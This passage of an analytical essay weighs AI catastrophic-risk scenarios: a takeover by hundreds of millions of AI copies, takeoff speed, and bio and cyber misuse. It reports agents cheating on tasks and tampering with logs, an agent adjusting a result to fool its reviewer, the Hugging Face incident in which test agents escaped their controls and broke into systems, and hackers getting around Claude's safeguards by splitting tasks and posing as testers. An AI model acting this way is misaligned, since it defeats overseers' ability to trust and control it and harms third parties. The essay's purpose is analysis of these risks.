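Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing that went into training could therefore run the system for

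10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Spread over many machines, that is 300 million copies working for a year each. The number is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer calculations, and their numbers would grow.

The number of copies depends on how much more computing it takes to train the AI than to run it. If training took a thousand times less computing and the computing needed to run each copy stayed the same, this calculation would give 300,000 copies, about the population of a medium-sized city. Karnofsky chose figures for a fairly early arrival of such AI and says a later date would make the number larger.

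He also assumes, "for some weird reason", that the AI systems all want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, since his essay is only about whether they could win. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that this assumes the whole population of AIs can coordinate fluidly, perhaps better than people could. Hundreds of millions of people have never coordinated in secret on anything. Copies of one model might do better, because they have the same training and would probably respond to the same opportunity in the same way. But that also makes them easier to study, because a developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them.

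*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that the economy could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in about a year, or find uses for them outside certain kinds of office work. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's timetable, but it weakens his conclusion only a little. There would be just as many copies if it took ten years to put them to work, and the scenario would then be closer to Christiano's.

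Grace (2022) makes a deeper criticism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, arguing that people are powerful mainly because they belong to societies that share knowledge, and that individual intelligence contributes little. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Similarly, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo the Manhattan Project, which employed 100,000 people. AI systems also have no legal rights, and their earnings go to their owners, so they may do an enormous amount of work without gaining power.

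Her point about societies works well against scenarios in which one clever machine takes over, but less well against Karnofsky's scenario, because 300 million cooperating copies would be something like a society. Her point about ownership applies to both. The AI systems would have to get money and computers that legally belong to someone else, and Karnofsky has to assume that they could do this through human allies or by deceiving the companies that run them.

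### Whether a slow takeoff still produces one winner

Christiano, Carlsmith and Karnofsky all describe danger from many AI systems at once. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could leave a single project, or its AI, able to take over the world. He has since withdrawn his main argument, and the mistake he found in it is directly relevant to how much protection slow progress gives.

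Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the original argument for how a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years technologically ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it makes progress 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so one company might start ahead, keep its discoveries secret, and still be ahead when its lead becomes decisive.

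The mistake was treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover 10 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone works ten times faster, the rivals need less than four months to find those 30 ideas, and the company would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Kokotajlo compares AI companies to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one entering three seconds before the other. With only their engines, they would stay three seconds apart. But if a wind, which stands for public research, provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. He concludes that a decisive lead is less likely the more groups contribute to progress. This supports David Sacks's view that competition among AI companies makes it harder for one to dominate.

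Kokotajlo didn't abandon the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. When a commenter asked whether such an advantage might depend on the number of ideas rather than the time it takes to copy them, which would make the shrinking gap in months matter less, he answered "maybe".

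By the time he wrote the review, he had come to think a version of Christiano's second scenario was the most plausible path to doom. He described it as a coup in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to join together and replace the old order. Close competition between companies gives little protection against such a coup, because AI systems from several companies could take part.

### The case that slow change allows correction

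The main objection to all of these scenarios is Collier's, that slow change gives developers time to find misalignment and fix it. Carlsmith quotes a version from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that if progress is gradual and AI systems develop dangerous aims, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. They presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same horrible and confusing way.

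AI could help defend against a takeover. In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's introductory essay, a critic pointed out that vastly superhuman AI would arrive in a world that already had AI systems expert in programming, AI research and computer security. An AI attempting a takeover would have to get past defenders who were using those systems.

Grace adds that employers have good reason to distrust systems whose aims they can't check, so they may prefer a person with good software even when an AI would do the job slightly better. If people do lose influence, she expects a slower loss to be easier to stop, for instance by subsidising human workers or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage.

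Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and thinks correction might well be enough to avert a catastrophe. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after a series of accidents, and people have so far chosen not to clone human beings. He expects early, containable cases of AI seeking power, which he calls "warning shots", but he gives three reasons not to rely on them.

Noticing a problem doesn't solve it. If developers punish a model for lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect, and both lead to the same test results. A more capable system is also better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. The warning shots may therefore stop while the underlying aims stay the same, and people may decide that the earlier incidents were just the mistakes of a less intelligent model. Some developers will also go ahead even when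 they know about the danger. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remained a serious problem more than 30 years later.

The second reason is the most troubling, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, of which 90 show up in tests and 10 appear only when the model could get away with them. If each round of repairs removes half of the visible ones, about 3 of the 90 remain after five rounds. The test results have improved by 97%, but the model still has about 13 bad tendencies, including the 10 dangerous ones. Another year of the same testing would improve the results further without removing any of the 10. A slow takeoff helps with these only if researchers use the time to invent tests that reveal them.

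### Deception in current models

If the objection is right, misbehaviour should show up in weak systems first, and it has. Agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours or more, according to an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers February and March 2026. The summary attributes this to training that rewards the result of a task and not honest effort. This is a small example of the problem with proxies, since the developers wanted working software but rewarded whatever passed the test.

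METR also examined 44 incidents of misalignment and found deception in about 25 of them. In five, the AI did something that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. Something had already gone wrong in all 44 cases, so these figures don't measure how often models deceive people in general. They do show that people can catch deception in current models, though a careful user might miss some of it.

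In one example, an agent that had cheated on a task was thinking about the person who would review its work. It widened a confidence interval, the range within which a result probably lies, so that its answer would "look plausible". Anthropic itself published the case in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test, which is how the ten hidden tendencies in the calculation would stay hidden. The agent with the confidence interval more simply took its reviewer into account while hiding one piece of cheating. A model would need that ability, among others, for longer-term deception, but this isn't evidence that the agent had a long-term aim to protect.

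### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An unreleased OpenAI research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

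Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they don't seem to have been trying to harm it. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that they were looking for answers to help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated on a shared message board over several days. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

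Carlsmith's 2021 list of possible warning shots included AI systems that break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources and manipulate their reward channels. The July incident involved all three and happened during ordinary development, without an intelligence explosion. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI systems will exceed their authority only after a sudden leap in ability.

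The incident was far from an attempt to take power. The agents were pursuing a high score on one test. As far as the published accounts show, they weren't trying to secure resources for later use, avoid being shut down for good, or gain authority over people. The incident is some evidence for Carlsmith's third step, that developers find it hard to build systems that stay within their limits. It is much weaker evidence on the fourth step, and almost no evidence on whether such behaviour would grow until people lost control. This kind of cheating might even be easier to fix than a hidden long-term aim, because developers know what the agents were pursuing.

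The Hugging Face breach is also an unusually good test of the claim that slow progress gives developers time to respond. OpenAI had enough time but didn't act on the warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and failed to act on them.

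OpenAI's response was more encouraging. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, brought in outside security advisers, and by 26 August had published a detailed report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report promises better security for research systems, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central team for handling incidents. It also claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company already had safeguards that could have caught the problem but wasn't using them on the models that needed them most.

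Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the repairs will work. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks in which the behaviour developed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outsiders investigating future cases should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

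Those questions matter because of Carlsmith's first worry about correction. OpenAI can train its models until they stop breaking out of tests, but it would be hard to tell from outside whether the models then respect their limits in general or only where they expect monitoring. Investigators would have time to look into this during a takeoff lasting years, whereas the behaviour that began in May would have gone unnoticed throughout a two-month takeoff.

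### A plateau, steady progress or later arrival

A permanent plateau near 2026 capabilities would probably block this route. Carlsmith's first step would fail because nobody would build systems with all the abilities he describes, and Karnofsky's calculation depends on an AI that can do everything a remote worker can. Companies could still hand more work to the AI they already have, and so let badly chosen proxies guide more of it. Break-ins like the one in July could also do more damage as agents became more common. But because the systems would have stopped getting more capable, a fix that worked one year would be much more likely to work the next.

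Steady progress doesn't prevent misaligned AI from gaining control over years, and Christiano wrote his story with steady progress in mind. Evidence for a slow takeoff should still make people less worried, but how much less depends on how they use the extra time. The events of 2026 show that gradual progress produces early warnings, as the objection predicted, and that a leading developer can overlook them for two months. A government that wants the safety of a slow takeoff therefore needs a way to ensure that developers look for warnings and act on them.

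Later arrival would mostly delay the danger rather than change its nature. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that his readers would expect to live to see whether he was right, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular date. The extra decades could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well, though the systems of the 2050s may work so differently that lessons from the 2020s don't apply. By then, the world would probably also have more computers to run copies of a misaligned AI, and more automated factories and weapons for those copies to control.

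## Misuse of AI for biological and cyber attacks

An AI system can also contribute to a catastrophe by doing what its user asks. This requires a model good enough to help with an attack, someone who wants to carry one out, and defences too weak to stop it. All three conditions can hold whether the model became that good quickly or slowly.

AI becomes dangerous for biological and cyber attacks once it is capable enough to help people carry them out, whether it reaches that level quickly or slowly. The speed matters mainly because it affects how long defenders have to prepare. Slow progress can therefore make misuse less dangerous, but it can't show that AI is still below the dangerous level. Somebody has to test the models to find that out.

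Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the same logic by defining levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Each company decides when its own models have reached a level, so the level it assigns partly reflects how cautious it wants to be.

### Biological thresholds in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy requires these protections once a model reaches a certain ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once the company can't show that the model is well below that point. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected models in the near future might need them. Anthropic had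 not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

Some of these protections are separate AI systems that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic worried most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get around a model's safeguards and would let someone obtain help throughout a long weapons project. Other protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. One such protection limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. In a hypothetical case where the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is a megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days.

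OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, about three weeks before Sacks's post. For the first time, it treated a release as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The release was ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that Agent could give such help, and described the decision as a precaution. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the system answered four out of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, while OpenAI's earlier o3 had averaged 1.5. Experts thought Agent could help people substantially, especially those who already had laboratory experience.

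The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks on the safeguards of OpenAI's Agent, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. But a week earlier, Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information, and testers found that it would give instructions for making nerve agents. One developer's safeguards offer little protection if an attacker can switch to another developer's model.

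OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days before Sacks's post, placed the reasoning version of GPT-5, like Agent before it, in the High category for biology and chemistry as a precaution. It also reported that the model had improved only modestly at the work involved in AI self-improvement and remained below High in that category. Sacks could have cited the self-improvement finding as evidence that no takeoff was under way, but it had no bearing on the biology and chemistry classification.

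The High label is still weak evidence that GPT-5 was dangerous. SecureBio, an outside group, compared versions of GPT-5 and o3 without their usual refusals and found them broadly similar in biology. OpenAI released o3 before it treated any model as High, so two models with about the same ability received different labels. Both did impressively in virology, though only on a written test. They scored around 42%, while human experts averaged about 23% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

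### The laboratory trial

Someone who can pass a written test on laboratory work may still do that work badly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with the practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between late June and late August 2025. They worked alone, without being told which methods or materials to use, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless.

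The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

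| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The percentages in the top row represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The difference in the second row narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept coming. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner than the other group.

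Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less successful, to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so AI probably helped somewhat.

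The trial was better suited to ruling out a very large effect than to detecting a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while the experts and superforecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result depends on nine people, which is too few to prove that AI doesn't help.

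The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

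The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI, and nobody seems to have published a trial of similar size with 2026 models. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a well-funded team with trained scientists can make much better use of an AI system than a student who has never grown cells in a lab. But Anthropic was assessing its own model and has not shown the effect in a controlled experiment.

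Even an accurate estimate of how much AI helps each person leaves out how many people attempt an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, the overall chance rises to about 1.4%. If AI also makes the project look feasible to ten times as many people, it rises to about 13%. These figures are invented except the 1.4, which the trial estimated for separate tasks and not for a whole attack. A trial that recruits its participants can't measure how many people would have given up on the idea without AI.

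### Skill and materials as bottlenecks

The main objection to the biological route is that most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of practical skill, suitable equipment and hard-to-buy materials, rather than a lack of knowledge. The trial gives this objection considerable support. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, yet only about one in 17 completed the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention, then combine the separate stages into one project.

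The history of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult in Michael Nielsen's example, also supports the objection. Nielsen reports that it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. By one historian's account, the police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. The cult had money, scientists and the intention to bring about an apocalypse, but it killed dozens of people, which fell short of its aim by a factor of many thousands.

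Nielsen concludes instead that such groups have mostly lacked competence, which AI could supply. The evidence so far suggests that AI most helps people who already have some competence. The experts who assessed ChatGPT Agent expected it to help people with laboratory experience most, and such people could notice the mistakes that caused beginners in the trial to fail. Hands-on skill may also be less of a barrier than it seems. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

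Machines may eventually do some of the manual work. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5, without its usual refusals, could program a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. GPT-5 scored 0.15 and people scored 0.22, so in August 2025 it could at best automate part of the work.

Materials are probably the stronger bottleneck, partly because the controls Nielsen considered, on equipment and DNA orders, would work even if every AI model helped attackers. Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for openly available protein models, although further training might undo it. Nielsen cites an earlier finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

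The bottlenecks therefore greatly reduce the danger from lone beginners, but reduce the danger from trained groups less. They are a better reason for calm than anything in the reception of GPT-5. This reason doesn't depend on takeoff being slow, and would hold for a while even if AI started improving explosively tomorrow, because attackers would still need a laboratory. If someone removed the bottlenecks, modest AI progress would no longer be reassuring.

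### Cyberattacks and simulated networks

Testers can measure an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks more directly, by letting it attack a simulated network. Hackers have also used AI against real networks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

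Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The hackers got around the safeguards by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude that it was helping a security company with legitimate tests. They broke into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the hackers had to check its work.

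Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September, about five weeks after Sacks's post. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI had placed that model below High in cybersecurity, and outside testers at Pattern Labs had concluded it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. GPT-5 solved 17 of their 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The espionage shows that skilled people could get a lot of work out of the AI of 2025, even though it was unreliable when left alone. It doesn't prove the testers wrong about GPT-5, because the spies used a different model, Claude.

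By the following spring, models needed much less supervision. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text.

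A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

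AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is slightly less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth. Its longest estimates depend on only six tasks.

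These simulations are easier than real attacks on well-run organisations. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but that nobody yet knew whether it would succeed against good defences.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

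In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for the lower level, High, that the company had already built into an earlier general-purpose model.

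| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgment of its cyber ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Safeguards for High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |

OpenAI's assessment rose from "below High" to "Critical" in just under 13 months without an intelligence explosion. During that time, the company kept releasing models with version numbers like 5.4 and 5.5.

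OpenAI made the designation itself, and AI companies benefit from publicity about how powerful their products are. But this publicity has substantial drawbacks for the company. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to these tools and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The company designed the safeguards to stop malicious users and to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions.

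Cyber ability also led the US government to restrict access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred people who weren't US citizens from using either model. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the reported reason was that Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system for blocking such attempts.

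### The balance of offence and defence

When AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack, Sacks replied that Mythos was "not magic" and "not a doomsday device". He agreed that such models could automate cyber tasks, but argued that they find flaws already in the software, so using them to repair those flaws will make systems safer. Asianet Newsable's *AI not a 'doomsday device' in cybersecurity, says David Sacks* (2026) reports that he expected a "big upgrade cycle" followed by a new balance between AI-assisted attack and defence.

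This is a much better argument than the one from slow progress. Its premise is that AI has become capable of something dangerous, and it gives a reason the danger might be manageable. If attackers and defenders search the same program with equally good tools, and the defenders search first, there may be little left for the attackers to find.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites this as evidence that earlier AI was already good at finding flaws. It also notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on several tests and was released without causing a disaster.

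Defenders have clearly benefited. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase probably came from the extra spending rather than a better model. Epoch thinks Mythos improved more clearly at exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

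That matters because a repair protects only the people who install it. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the repair each month. If attackers need two months to build an attack after a flaw becomes public, a quarter of the computers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to three days, 93% are still vulnerable, even though defenders install the repair at the same rate and the software company may have released it on the first day.

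Sacks expected all the leading models, including Chinese ones, to have these abilities within about six months, and he wanted defenders to get access before attackers did. At the rate in the example, fewer than 2% of computers would still be vulnerable after six months. If halving the number takes a year, as it might for hospital machines or old factory equipment, about 71% would still be vulnerable. His argument may therefore hold for a software company with a good security team but not for a water utility with old computers.

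Epoch concluded that making the abilities of Mythos widely available would probably lead to far more successful attacks unless people repaired security flaws much faster. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, also warned that defenders had little time: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The balance is less favourable to defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. An engineer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers within hours. Immunising people takes longer, because a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and people have to be persuaded to take it. AI can help design the vaccine, but it can't do much about those other steps. Biological defence therefore depends more on preventing attacks.

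### Whether cyberattacks could be catastrophic

No cyberattack has come close to causing mass death. The hackers who used Claude Code were stealing information, and the weakly defended networks in AISI's tests belong to the kind of company whose failure would hurt its customers and owners but not society as a whole. Even a very bad attack of this kind would be serious but not catastrophic in the sense used here.

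An attacker would have to do far more to kill people on a large scale. Most people would survive a day without power, but they might not survive months of it across a whole country. Attackers could cause that only if they damaged equipment faster than engineers could repair or replace it. Automation makes this more plausible, because one group could attack a thousand sites at once and exhaust the teams that would normally help each other. Cooling Tower shows that models are getting better at handling industrial systems, but no published test shows that they could keep a country's electricity off for months.

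Cyberattacks could also cause deaths indirectly by making other dangers worse. An attack on military systems might start a war, especially if the victim blamed the wrong country. Hackers might steal the weights of a model that could help with biological attacks and run it without safeguards, which is why Anthropic included protection against theft in its 2025 measures.

The evidence is strongest where the likely harm is smaller. AI has been shown to be good at cyberattacks, but these probably won't cause mass death by themselves. A biological attack could, but the only large laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners modest help at most. It would be a mistake to present the evidence on cyberattacks and the possible death toll of a biological attack as a single finding. Someone could reasonably think that either catastrophe is unlikely, but they would need to justify that view by showing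 that laboratory work is difficult, materials are hard to get, or damaged systems can be repaired quickly, because the pace of AI progress doesn't establish any of these.

### Existing capabilities, steady progress and delay

A plateau would do less to prevent misuse than to prevent an AI takeover, because existing capabilities would remain and spread. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only a few months, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. People can also get more out of an existing model by letting it do more computing. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's simulations as testers raised the computing limit, up to the highest limit they tried. As computing becomes cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford long attempts, even if nobody builds a better model.

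Defenders would benefit from a plateau too. Software companies could fix the flaws that the best models can find, with no new model exposing more every few months, and Sacks's balance might then arrive. In biology, the outcome would depend on where progress stopped. If the models of 2026 help beginners only slightly more than those of 2025, a permanent plateau would leave the danger from beginners fairly small, and governments would have years to improve their checks on DNA orders.

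Models may have reached their present cyber abilities through steady progress alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, described frontier models' capabilities as still "on trend" while acknowledging that the models could perform complex cyber tasks by themselves. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. If Epoch is right, on-trend progress would have reached the same level by about November 2026, giving the world seven valuable extra months to prepare for the same problem.

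Close competition, which Sacks found reassuring in August 2025, makes misuse harder to prevent. If five companies reach a dangerous level of capability within a few months of each other, an attacker needs only one of them to have poor safeguards. If each company independently has a 90% chance of protecting its model well, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. There would be fewer models to secure if one company were far ahead, though that would be more worrying for other reasons.

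A delay in AGI's arrival is mostly irrelevant to cybersecurity, because AI that can help hackers already exists. Even if Krishnan is right that AGI is decades away, hackers had Claude Code in 2025. A long delay would matter more for the weapons Nielsen fears, which might require AI far more capable than today's. Governments could use the time to build vaccine factories and secure dangerous materials. These measures would also protect people against natural epidemics and attackers who don't use AI.

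## Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published about six months before GPT-5, describes a catastrophic risk that requires neither an attacker who misuses AI nor AI systems that seek power. In this scenario, companies, governments and private individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Each decision may be sensible, but after enough of them people have little say in how their societies run.

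The argument starts with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do what workers and soldiers do, institutions have less reason to look after them.

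This resembles the "whimper" in Christiano's story, where AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. But Kulveit and colleagues think humans could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

### Economy, culture and state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, a share that has held for over a century. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, income will no longer go mainly to workers, and companies will produce for whoever receives it.

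Several pressures push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that waits for human approval is slower than rivals that don't. A trained model can run all night on thousands of computers, and its owner pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. The expectation of automation also encourages it. Students who think AI will soon do accountancy won't train for it, so companies will have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to use AI.

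Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, in which beliefs and customs spread from person to person and compete. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as they say. The example is also weak evidence of a culture that no longer needs people, since Sydney spread only because people found it fascinating.

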